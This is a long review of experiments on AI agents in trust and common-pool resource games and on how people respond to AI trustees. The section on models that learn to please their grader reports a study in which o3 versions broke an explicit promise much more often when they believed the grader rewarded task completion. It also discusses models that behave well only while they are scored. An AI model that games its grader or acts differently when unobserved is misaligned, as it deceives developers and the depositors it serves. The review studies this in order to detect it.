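The last figure is uncertain because the paper gives it as 55% "of these", which would mean the 26 games that lasted. But 55% of 26 isn't a whole number, while 55% of all 40 games is exactly 22, so the higher figure may be right.

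The equal rule did badly in the way theory predicts. People stopped returning money, the pool ran out, and everybody ended up with similarly little. The equal and mixed rules left smaller gaps between players than the AI did, which illustrates why minimising the gap is a risky objective. The proportional rule kept the pool from running out more often, but by the end it was never supporting all four players.

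Under the AI, games that lasted to the end were more equal when total earnings were higher, whereas under the proportional rule higher earnings went with more inequality. In longer simulations with the virtual players, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the AI, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule, though how long it lasted under the AI varied enormously from game to game.

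### Short exclusions and a more generous AI when the pool is full

The AI often gave nothing to players who had kept their money, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a fairly generous offer, apparently to coax them back into returning money. The generosity had a practical purpose, since a player who receives less than one unit can't return anything because the game accepts only whole units.

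The AI also split the pool more equally when the pool was large. The researchers confirmed this by giving it false pool sizes in games with virtual players. When they told it the pool was a tenth of its true size, it divided the money about as unequally as the proportional rule does. When they exaggerated the size, its offers became more equal.

The AI's reward did not favour equality. A single player who received the whole pool and returned 71% would keep 57 units a round, the same total as four players sharing. Sharing was probably worthwhile because of how the players behaved. In simulations, a lone player tended to return more than the pool could hold, which wasted money that somebody could have kept. With all four players active, returns under the AI were close to the ideal 71%, so readmitting excluded players to a full pool raised total earnings. In a game where a lone player returned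 exactly the right amount, the same objective could have left the other three players with nothing.

### A simpler rule that players preferred

A neural network's decisions are hard to explain to the people they affect, so Koster and colleagues looked for a formula that could replace the network. They kept the mixture of equal and proportional splits but let *w* depend on the size of the pool. After trying many versions on the virtual players, they chose *w* = (pool ÷ 200)²². The large exponent keeps the split almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

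| Pool | *w*, the weight on an equal split | Offer to a player who returned nothing last round |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | Less than 0.1 |

An excluded player waits while the others rebuild the pool, then returns with enough money to take part properly. Formulas that shared more when the pool was low did worse, because readmitted players received too little to contribute.

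A second experiment compared this simple rule with the AI and the proportional rule, using 40 groups for each. Players earned more under the simple rule and the AI than under the proportional rule. Earnings under the first two did not differ significantly, and the simple rule produced the most equal outcomes of the three. The researchers then trained a new AI on all 990 games collected so far and ran a third experiment with 80 groups for each method. The new AI earned the players more than the simple rule did, but with more inequality. In further simulations, adding a penalty for inequality to the AI's reward lowered total earnings. High earnings and equality therefore did not always go together as they had in the first experiment, and an agent that pursues only the total can be expected to give up some equality once it learns how to raise the total by doing so.

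Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the AI, because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the AI's goal, which was for all players to make as much money as possible. The difference in ratings could therefore reflect the explanation, the decisions or both. The AI also gave players more reason to complain, since it sometimes excluded those who had just returned a sizeable amount, while the simple rule mostly excluded those who had returned little.

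These preferences would matter more in a market than in the experiment, where nobody could take their money elsewhere. If customers can leave, a rule that earns them slightly less but keeps them as customers could produce a larger total over time, and an AI trained only on players who have to stay would never learn this.

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage would fade with experience. Eighty groups played three games in a row, half with the retrained AI and half with the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round. To give the proportional rule a better chance, the researchers told players under it that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. Players under the AI earned more in all three games. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the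 proportional rule fell.

This is strong evidence for a laboratory study, with nearly 5,000 participants across the project and several rounds of testing on new people. But the participants all came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and Koster and colleagues warn that the same principles may not work in more complex settings. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the pool experiments, say research of this kind is mostly at the proof-of-concept stage.

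### Similar policies in other games

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gives some reason to think the conciliatory policy isn't specific to this game. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), groups of 16 people played a game in which cooperating cost a player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. An AI trained partly on how much money the players accumulated suggested which players should connect or separate, and the players could refuse.

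Groups with the AI ended with a cooperation rate of 77.7%, compared with 42.8% when the connections never changed. A rule that grouped cooperators together and cut them off from defectors reached only 61.2%. The AI instead tended to place defectors in small neighbourhoods of cooperators, though it did so less towards the end. As with the pool, a simple rule that copied this policy worked about as well.

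The drawback was that defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average throughout the game. An objective that counts only the total does not penalise this if it keeps the group cooperating, but the cooperators might object. A savings agent with the same objective could similarly offer its best terms to customers who had treated it badly.

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, extended the pool game to networks where each player belongs to several overlapping pools. Cooperation fell to nearly zero under equal division. Proportional division kept it at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A trained planner raised cooperation to close to 100% and had a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. All the players were simulated and followed a fixed formula, so the study supports the logic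 of the earlier result but adds no evidence about people.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people invest with an AI trustee trained to maximise the two players' combined earnings. Several studies come close. Duggins and colleagues trained trustees to give some weight to the other player's earnings, but also to avoid gaps between the players' earnings, and tested them only with other agents. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on self-interest and another on a moral rule based on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They tested both as trustees, but trained neither to maximise total earnings. The models in *Social Priors* (2026) were trained to be prosocial or antisocial, but played only as investors. In *Humanlike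 AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people invested with an AI trustee, but the researchers told them it was trying to maximise its own points.

Filling this gap requires a game in which repayment doesn't cancel out, such as Lu and colleagues' trust game. The two players have 100 points between them in every version if the trustee keeps the money, and 100, 120 or 140, depending on the version, if the trustee shares it. A welfare-maximising trustee would be indifferent when the total is 100 either way and would share in the other two versions, even in a single round.

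Lu and colleagues also reproduce the choices that 112 people made in these games for a 2024 study by Van Leeuwen and Alger. As trustees, they shared about 23% of the time when sharing left the total unchanged, 30% when it added 20 points and 46% when it added 40. Sharing also cost the trustee less in the versions where it added more, so the increase may not reflect concern for the total. Stringhi's experiment is better evidence, because doubling the investor's payoffs raised the gain in the total from €5 to €13 while the trustee's cost of sharing stayed at €3. If trustees had cared mainly about the total, they should have shared more often, but they shared less than half as often as before.

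## Testing which objective a language model acts on

A designer can state any of the three objectives in one sentence of a system prompt, but the model may not act on it, because training has already given the model habits in games about money. Before training GPT-4o on self-interest and on a moral rule, Lu and colleagues tried describing each motive in the system prompt. The model cooperated at high rates under both descriptions, and its choices didn't change with the payoffs in the way either motive requires.

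The model's repayments as trustee are a better guide to its objective, because the three objectives should lead to different repayments if the tester chooses the right games.

### A test with the model as trustee

Suppose the model plays the ten-round game against a scripted investor, who sends all 20 units as long as the previous repayment was at least 30 and otherwise stops for good. The model knows this rule and the number of rounds. In each of the first nine rounds, repaying 30 out of 60 is consistent with all three objectives. A self-interested trustee repays 30 to get the next deposit. An inequity-averse trustee with β above 1/2 that compares payoffs within each round repays 30 because both sides then have 30. A welfare-maximising trustee repays 30 or more because each new deposit adds 40 to the total.

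The repayments in the first row below are invented.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's repayment (invented) | 30 | 32 | 30 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 27 |
| Self-interested prediction | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse prediction | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Over the first nine rounds, each formula misses by a total of 6 units. In the tenth round, the self-interested formula misses by 27 and the inequity-averse one by 3. Averages would hide most of this difference, since a perfectly selfish trustee repays 45% of the money over the whole game and a perfectly inequity-averse one repays 50%.

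The welfare-maximising formula also fits these data, because it allows any repayment in the last round. To distinguish it from the others, the experimenter can increase the trustee's repayment in round ten by half. The selfish trustee still repays nothing. The inequity-averse trustee repays 24, which leaves both sides with 36, and the welfare-maximising trustee repays all 60, because each unit repaid now becomes 1.5.

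Other changes to the game separate the objectives in other ways:

| Change to the game | Self-interested | Inequity-averse | Welfare-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investor sends 20 whatever happens | Repays nothing | Repays 30 | Indifferent |
| The trustee also starts each round with 20 | Still repays 30 | Repays 40 | Still repays 30 or more |
| The end is random, and the chance of another round is only 0.4 | Repays nothing | Repays 30 | Repays 30 or more |
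| One deposit is far larger than all the others | Keeps it | Repays up to equality | Repays enough to bring in the next deposit |

The tester should also describe the investor in different ways, for instance as a person, a company or another program. None of the formulas has a term for what kind of investor it is, so a change in repayments would mean that something else is affecting the model, or that the model doesn't count everyone's earnings.

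A model that repays in round ten may have failed to account for that round being the last. Researchers can check this by running the same model with an instruction to maximise its own total. If it still repays in the last round, its repayment without the instruction is weak evidence of a generous objective. Because language models choose partly at random, researchers need to repeat each version of the game many times.

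### Evidence that the last round matters

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. The last-round results come from cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Neither player in these games is a trustee, but the same logic applies.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in each round through the ninth, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round. Overall, Gemini cooperated 56% of the time and Claude 72%, and it would be hard to tell from those rates alone that Gemini stopped cooperating in the last round.

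Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but accepts that they may just not reason backwards from the last round. The newest models in the study also played each game only once against each scripted opponent. These models now have successors, which may behave quite differently, so the results apply only to the versions tested. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's small models it rose from 8% to 57% over several versions.

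The length of the game matters in less predictable ways. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the probability that a repeated game would continue after each round. For most models, earnings peaked when the game lasted about 13 rounds on average, and cooperation was also near its highest at that length. In longer games some models did better and others worse, although by simple algebra a longer future should make cooperation easier to sustain. A tester who tried only one length could easily rank the models wrongly.

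### Fitting a formula to the choices

Real choices rarely match any formula exactly, so researchers estimate which weights fit best. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use a score that covers most of the objectives compared here. Leaving out a term for environmental effects, it is:

*U* = *p*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *e*|*X* − *Y*|

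*X* is the model's earnings and *Y* is its partner's. *p* is the weight on money, *a* is the share of that weight given to the partner's money, and *e* is the weight on the gap between their earnings. The objective is self-interested when *a* and *e* are zero, welfare-maximising when *a* is one half and *e* is zero, and gap-minimising when *p* is zero and *e* is positive. When *a* is zero and *e* is positive, the objective is inequity-averse, with equal penalties for earning more or less than the partner.

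The analysis assumes that a model is more likely to pick an action with a higher score, but doesn't always pick the highest. Further parameters allow for caring less about later rounds, looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and making random errors. The analysis estimates all of these together with the weights. Otherwise a model that looked only one step ahead would appear selfish, because in many games the reward for generosity comes later.

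Abels and colleagues tested three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, on 500 scenarios in each of three games where a player's interest conflicts with the group's. The games lasted up to five rounds, and the researchers told the models the rule their scripted partner followed. They also gave the models 15 sets of one-off choices, many about how to divide money.

With no instructions about what to value, all three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own in the one-off choices, but almost none in the games. A company that relied on the one-off choices would therefore deploy a nearly self-interested model, believing that it maximised welfare. Weights estimated in one game helped predict choices in the others, so games are probably the better test, although none of these was a trust game.

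A model's role also seems to affect which objective it acts on. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models allocate resources among others over a long period. Most models favoured total output even when that produced severe inequality, and persuasion could shift their allocations. Designers can't infer from these results what the same models would do with money they could keep.

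Even an objective that closely fits a language model's choices may not be the one it acts on. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a language model graded traits, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5", and adjusted the grades until its choices resembled those of 78,657 people in ten game roles. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough for a close match. Altruism and fairness weren't needed, though few economists would conclude that people have neither. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't establish what motivates people, and the same caution applies to language models.

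### Language models as trustees

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) reports how ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard played one-round and six-round trust games. The researchers gave the models no persona, or told them to play as a selfish or an unselfish person. Both players started with 12 points, and the researchers tripled what the investor sent. The figures below are the average share of all their points, including the starting 12, that trustees returned. For six-round games, the figures cover only the first round.

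| Persona | Rounds | ChatGPT-4 | Claude | Bard | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | 32% | 23% | About 27% | 17% |
| None | Six | 51% | 21% | 17% | 34% |
| Selfish | One | 7% | 0% | 17% | 18% |
| Selfish | Six | 19% | 0% | 9% | 28% |
| Unselfish | One | 50% | About 38% | 37% | 20% |
| Unselfish | Six | 53% | 29% | 32% | 37% |

The people were 82 women from an earlier experiment. The "selfish" and "unselfish" rows show those who had given away the least and the most in a separate task.

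Personas changed the models' choices at least twice as much as switching models did, but not always in a useful way. In the six-round game, ChatGPT-4 returned hardly more with an unselfish persona than with none. With a selfish persona, Claude returned nothing, even when five rounds remained. Among the human players, when the share repaid was 10 percentage points lower, the next deposit tended to be about 14 points lower. Against investors who responded this way, returning nothing in the first round would probably have cost Claude far more than it saved, so the selfish persona didn't produce the self-interested objective as defined here.

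These results are mainly of historical interest, because Ou and colleagues queried the models between November 2023 and January 2024. Each model also played both sides of the game, often playing many games in one reply, so it never faced an independent investor.

In Lu and colleagues' one-round games, the trustee had a simpler choice between sharing and keeping everything. GPT-4o shared 95% of the time, while people shared 33% of the time. Under the same prompts, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never shared. Across all the games, the β that best fits GPT-4o's choices is 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. With β at 0.61, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts sharing in all six versions of the trust game. But GPT-4o shared at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs, so a fixed habit of cooperating explains the data just as well. Lu and colleagues treat the estimates as a summary of behaviour,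 not a measurement of what the model values.

Another approach is to measure what a model expects trustees to do. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) show a model five past exchanges and ask what share the next trustee will return. They use its answer to randomly generate five new exchanges, then repeat the process with those, for 30 rounds. Because each batch is small, the starting data gradually lose their influence and the answers move towards what the model expected before seeing any exchanges.

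Yan and colleagues tried this on 20 models, with 270 separate runs for each. GPT-4.1's estimates came closest to what people actually repaid. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 gave lower estimates. Qwen2.5-72B's estimates clustered around two values, as if it were predicting repayments from two kinds of trustee.

A model may expect others to repay without repaying itself, so the researchers also had GPT-4.1 play the trustee after seeing one past exchange. They predicted its repayments by combining that exchange with its measured expectations. The predictions were off by about 0.12, where 1 is the whole tripled sum. Using human averages instead gave an error of 0.13, and assuming that every repayment was equally likely gave 0.16. The small differences suggest that much of the accuracy came from the example GPT-4.1 had just seen. The method may help spot models with unusual expectations, but it can't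 replace observing how much a model repays.

### Language models as investors

Most studies have the model play the investor, whose choices depend on how it expects to be treated as well as on its objective. In Ou and colleagues' study, all three models, playing the investor without a persona, sent about half their points in the one-round game, as people did. But the same models returned more than people did when they played the trustee, so a model that invests like a person won't necessarily act like one as trustee.

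Models may also send money for different reasons. In an early study, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 sent $6.90 out of $10 when the other player could repay and $6.30 when repayment was impossible. In Cox's experiment with people, the drop was four times as large. GPT-4 therefore sent almost all of the money for reasons other than expected repayment, either generosity or a habit that looked like it.

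The wording of the objective can matter more to an investor than the partner's behaviour. Li and colleagues paired o3-mini with a program that returned half of the tripled money. The model stopped investing when told to maximise profit, but earned 98% of the maximum when told to be helpful. When told to seek risk, it kept sending everything to a program that never repaid, and ended with nothing.

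*Social Priors* (October 2026) gives the clearest evidence that training can change how a model treats particular partners. It fine-tuned (further trained) copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum threads. All the copies read about the same tasks, but in one set of documents people mostly used AI assistants to help others, and in another they mostly used them to exploit others. Each copy then acted as an investor with $10 and saw records of how its partner had treated earlier investors.

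| Partner and record of ten exchanges | Sent after prosocial training | Sent after antisocial training |
|---|---|---|
| Person, repaid well | About $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI-assistant user, repaid well | About $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Person, repaid badly | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, repaid badly | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial copy trusted AI users half as much as other people with equally good records, although it expected about as much money back from those users as the prosocial copy did. The payoffs were the same, so none of the three formulas explains this. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The antisocial copy again sent less to a stranger, and it again sent more to the device than to a person with the same bad record. But this time the prosocial copy sent more to the device than the antisocial copy did.

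The models' beliefs changed even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text. A savings agent could plausibly become similarly suspicious of its customers from news stories about fraud. It is unknown whether it would then repay them less, because the models never played the trustee.

### Setting the objective by prompt or by fine-tuning

Newer models seem to follow broad personas better than GPT-4o did. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas with different priorities and estimated the weights that each one's choices implied. The estimated weight on the partner's money averaged 0.05 out of 1 for personas told to value only their own money, and 0.93 for those told to value only the partner's.

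Finer-grained instructions worked less well. The researchers meant some personas to give money a third of the total weight and others a half, but the estimated weights were almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.48. A persona told to care only about the environment gave the environment nearly all the weight in one game and 0.42 in another. A prompt can probably make one of these models self-interested or generous, but a designer who needs β to be 0.6 rather than 0.4 can't rely on a prompt to set it.

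Fine-tuning can produce a narrowly defined preference more precisely. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B towards two specified attitudes to risk. The model's answers closely matched the intended preferences on choices it hadn't seen in training, but these were the same kind of choices as the training ones.

Lu and colleagues tested how far such training carries over to other kinds of decision. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 examples for each objective, from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each example gave the payoffs, then reasoning about them, then the best choice under that objective. The moral objective gave equal weight to the player's own payoff and to what that payoff would be if the other player acted the same way.

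| How often the second player cooperated or shared | Untrained GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, after the first player cooperated | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game, as trustee | 95% | 55% | 88% |

As the second player in the prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested version did exactly what its objective requires. As a trustee, it should also have shared 0% of the time, since each game had one round and sharing always earned it fewer points than keeping, but it shared more than half the time. It also shared more often when keeping earned more, the opposite of what we would expect from self-interest. When sharing earned 50 points, it shared 40% of the time if keeping earned 80 and 82% of the time if keeping earned 90.

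Training also had the unintended effect of making the model always cooperate when it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even when its stated beliefs about the other player made that a losing choice. Lu and colleagues think this happened because the training examples included many games in which cooperating first was right.

In a test less similar to the original game, the models set prices against a competitor. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the price that theory predicts for selfish firms, the moral version charged less, and GPT-4o without this training charged more. When the prompt hinted at collusion, all three raised their prices, and GPT-4o came close to a monopolist's price. Training therefore changed behavior well outside the original game, but not reliably enough, so a savings agent would still need to be tested on repayments.

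### When a model has learned to please its grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores the model's behaviour and training reinforces whatever scores well. A model trained this way may learn to pursue the goal the scores are meant to encourage, or it may learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that. Both kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In a trust game, the second kind would repay generously if it concluded that the game was a test of generosity.

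In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on what its grader rewards or on what its developer prefers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents stating that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

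| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, even when that went against its developer's wishes. The researchers put these beliefs into training documents because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect it is being tested. They describe one case in which a model sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward this.

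These percentages come from unfinished versions of o3 on tasks that didn't involve money, so they are weak evidence of how often a released savings agent would behave this way. Still, the problem resembles that of the selfish trustee, who repays well until no deposit depends on it. A model that aims to please a grader may do the same until it thinks nobody is scoring it. The last-round test detects the selfish trustee but can miss this model, because round ten is still graded.

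More test games won't solve this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will do well in those too. A designer could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training one copy of the savings agent to believe that graders reward generous repayment, and another to believe that they reward keeping money for the company. If the two copies repaid very differently, good results in ordinary tests would be poor evidence of how the agent will treat depositors. A company could also compare the agent's repayments in tests with its repayments in live accounts, especially those to customers who are about to leave.

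## What people should be told about the AI and its objective

A company that has tested its agent knows something about the agent's objective, but the woman with the $200 can judge it only by what the company tells her and the repayments she has received. If she can't tell a good agent from a selfish one, the company may gain nothing by building the good one.

### When a conscience pays

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a self-interested person who could choose his own tastes would want a conscience. He gives the example of blushing, which may expose a lie and embarrass the liar. But where people need to be trusted, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. In his model, tastes develop because they help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive. Repaying an investor in the last round is one such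 action.

Applied to a single round of the trust game, the argument needs four premises:

- Trust creates a gain that the players would otherwise miss. Here an investor's 20 units become 60.
- A conscience changes what the trustee does once it holds the money, when repaying no longer earns it anything.
- The investor can detect the conscience before deciding whether to send.
- Trustees without a conscience can't cheaply fake the sign.

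Suppose the investor sends all 20 units or nothing, a trustee with a conscience repays 30, and a selfish one repays nothing. If investors can't tell them apart but three quarters of trustees have a conscience, investors will send to everybody. Selfish trustees then earn 60 and those with a conscience earn 30, so having a conscience costs a trustee 30. If investors can always tell, they will send only to trustees with a conscience, who still earn 30, while selfish trustees earn nothing.

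Real signs are somewhere in between. Let *a* be the chance that the sign identifies a trustee correctly, and suppose investors act on it. A trustee with a conscience earns 30*a* on average and a selfish one earns 60(1 − *a*), so the trustee with a conscience earns more when *a* is above two thirds. At 80% accuracy, for example, the trustee with a conscience earns 24 units and the selfish one earns 12. If half of all trustees have a conscience, investors also profit from following the sign only when *a* is above two thirds.

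Frank imagined a person who could choose his own tastes, and an AI's designer can actually choose the AI's. The fourth premise is the difficult one, because software has no involuntary signs of dishonesty like a blush, and any company can write "our agent treats you fairly" on its website whether or not it's true.

A company can tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, and it can also tell them what the AI is trying to achieve. Customers can't know from an "AI" label alone whether the agent is selfish or generous. Most of the experiments concern the label.

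### What an AI label does

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of AI involvement. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of labelling trustees as human or AI in a trust game. Each investor had 10 points and could keep them or give them all to one of two candidates, who then received 30. Before choosing, the investor could send both candidates the same question and read their replies. Both candidates decided how much they would return if chosen, and the investor saw both decisions at the end of the round. The pairs changed every round and everyone was anonymous, so investors could learn about human or AI trustees in general but couldn't build a relationship with one.

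The 975 participants played in groups, most of which included five AI trustees running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model received the rules and an invented personality, but no advice on strategy. In the first study, its planned returns averaged 19.1 of the 30 points, compared with 11.4 for the people in the same groups. An investor who chose the AI therefore gained about 9 points and left it with 11, a nearly equal split of the gains, while an investor who chose a person gained little more than a point.

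In that study the researchers didn't tell anyone that some candidates were AI. The AI trustees were still easy to spot in principle, because their messages averaged 120 characters and people's averaged 48. An investor who always picked the longer reply would have chosen the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds. Real investors chose the most profitable candidate in 63% of rounds, even in the second half of the game. They expected 13.7 points from the AI trustees and 12.8 from the human ones, so they had hardly noticed the difference between the two groups. A learning model fitted to their expectations suggests that they attributed the AI's generosity to people and people's selfishness to the AI.

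In the two later studies, the researchers told all participants that some candidates might be AI and labelled the candidates in half the groups.

| Condition | Chose a person | Chose an AI | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, first study | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Labels, first two of 10 rounds | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| Labels, last five of 10 rounds | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| No labels, last nine of 18 rounds | 41% | 50% | 9% |

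The labels at first made investors less willing to choose AI trustees, even though in the first two rounds they expected the AI to return at least as much as people would. With experience, they came to prefer the AI. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a shorter paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two studies, reports that labels reduced the amount investors lost through poor choices from 3.9 points to 2.7. By the last of the ten rounds, investors with labels expected 18.2 points from an AI and 13.4 from a person.

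In the 18-round study, investors without labels eventually chose the AI trustees more often too, but over time more of them stopped investing. Those who misjudged what candidates would return were more likely to stop.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found a less encouraging effect in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In their study, 2,905 participants played five games, and ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of a participant, who still received the money. In the trust game, both players had 5 units, and the investor could send 2, which became 6. When trustees decided for themselves, 74% of investors sent the money, but only 62% did when ChatGPT decided for the trustee. Trustees also returned slightly less, 2.35 units instead of 2.55, when ChatGPT rather than the investor had decided to trust them.

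When participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people. Letting people adjust ChatGPT to their own preferences didn't change how others treated it, and neither did previous experience with ChatGPT.

Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 investors play 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some labelled as human and some as AI. Each trustee had a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% chance of repaying, which investors had to discover. Investors treated human and AI trustees alike at first, but later invested more often with the AI ones. They reacted similarly to good outcomes from both, but were less likely to stop investing after a loss if the trustee was labelled as AI.

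Investment in human trustees fell faster when the chance of repayment was lower, but with AI trustees the chance of repayment made no significant difference to the decline. This tolerance could cost investors money, because a selfish agent can return less to people who forgive. A label that makes people more patient with poor repayments could therefore help a bad agent keep its depositors.

### Why the results differ

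In *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms*, Liefooghe, Min and Aarts (2023) ran a repeated trust game with 101 people and found the opposite of what Tan and colleagues found. Everyone played with the same program. Those who thought it was a person trusted it 43% of the time, while those who knew it was an algorithm trusted it 23% of the time, and their trust fell faster.

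Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played a person and half played a learning program. In each group, the researchers told some people truthfully whether their partner was a person or a program, and lied to the others. The program was better than people at keeping its partners cooperative, but people cooperated about 10 percentage points less if they believed they were playing a program, a difference that appeared in the second round and lasted for the rest of the game.

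| Experiment | Feedback | How the AI behaved compared with people | Effect of knowing it was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 10 or 18 rounds, changing partners | Returned far more | Chosen less at first, more later |
| Dvorak and colleagues | None | Repaid little in the trust game | Less trust |
| Tan and colleagues | 20 rounds with each partner | Preset chances of repaying | No effect at first, more trust later |
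| Liefooghe and colleagues | Two sets of 64 rounds, one partner | Same program under both labels | Less trust, falling faster |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | At least 50 rounds, one partner | Better at sustaining cooperation | Less cooperation throughout |

Differences in feedback explain part of the disagreement. Participants in the study by Dvorak and colleagues never learned what anyone else had done, so the experiment measured only their assumptions about ChatGPT. It is best compared with the first two rounds of Jiang and colleagues' labelled games, where investors also avoided the AI. Dvorak and colleagues accept that their result may not hold in repeated games.

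The kind of feedback matters too. Investors in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues saw what both candidates would have returned, so those who avoided AI trustees still learned how generous the AIs were. In an ordinary trust game, an investor who sends nothing doesn't find out what the trustee would have returned. A saver who refuses to use an AI agent is in the same position, unless somebody publishes what the agent paid other people.

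It also matters whether the AI reacts to distrust, because an AI that cooperates less when distrusted can partly confirm people's first impression of it. GPT-4o had no information about earlier rounds, so investors' early distrust couldn't make it less generous. The program that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used lowered its expectations when its partner defected, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Its expectations fell furthest when people knew it was a program.

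None of this explains why Tan and colleagues found growing trust while Liefooghe and colleagues found the reverse, since both used repeated games and trustees that didn't adapt. Comparison may explain it, because Tan and colleagues had each person play both human and AI trustees, while Liefooghe and colleagues gave each person only one kind of opponent. In the latter experiment, the supposed human was also the experimenter, whom participants had just met on a video call, and the players swapped roles after every round and played for points that were worth nothing. When Liefooghe and colleagues introduced the experimenter but said the opponent was an algorithm, people trusted the algorithm 30% of the time, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups. The samples are probably too small to settle the disagreement.

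In the study by Dvorak and colleagues, a real participant received the money no matter who made the decision, so beliefs about who receives an AI's money can't explain the fall in trust they found.

### Declaring the objective

Blonski and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when people know an AI's objective. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, each participant knew whether the opponent was a person, an algorithm that imitated people, or an algorithm that maximised its own payoff. The researchers also varied the probability that a game would continue after each round. Each participant played ten games, and the figures below leave out the first three.

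| Continuation probability | Opened by cooperating with a person | With the imitator | With the maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

Much of the low cooperation in the first two rows reflects what the algorithm did, not what the researchers said about it. The algorithm's behaviour changed along with its description, so these rows don't show that declaring a selfish objective is enough to nearly destroy cooperation in short games. At 0.40 and 0.55 the maximiser opened every game by defecting, and people had plenty of time to notice. In the first game, more than half of participants opened by cooperating, whichever opponent they had. Cooperation with the maximiser then dropped sharply in the second game.

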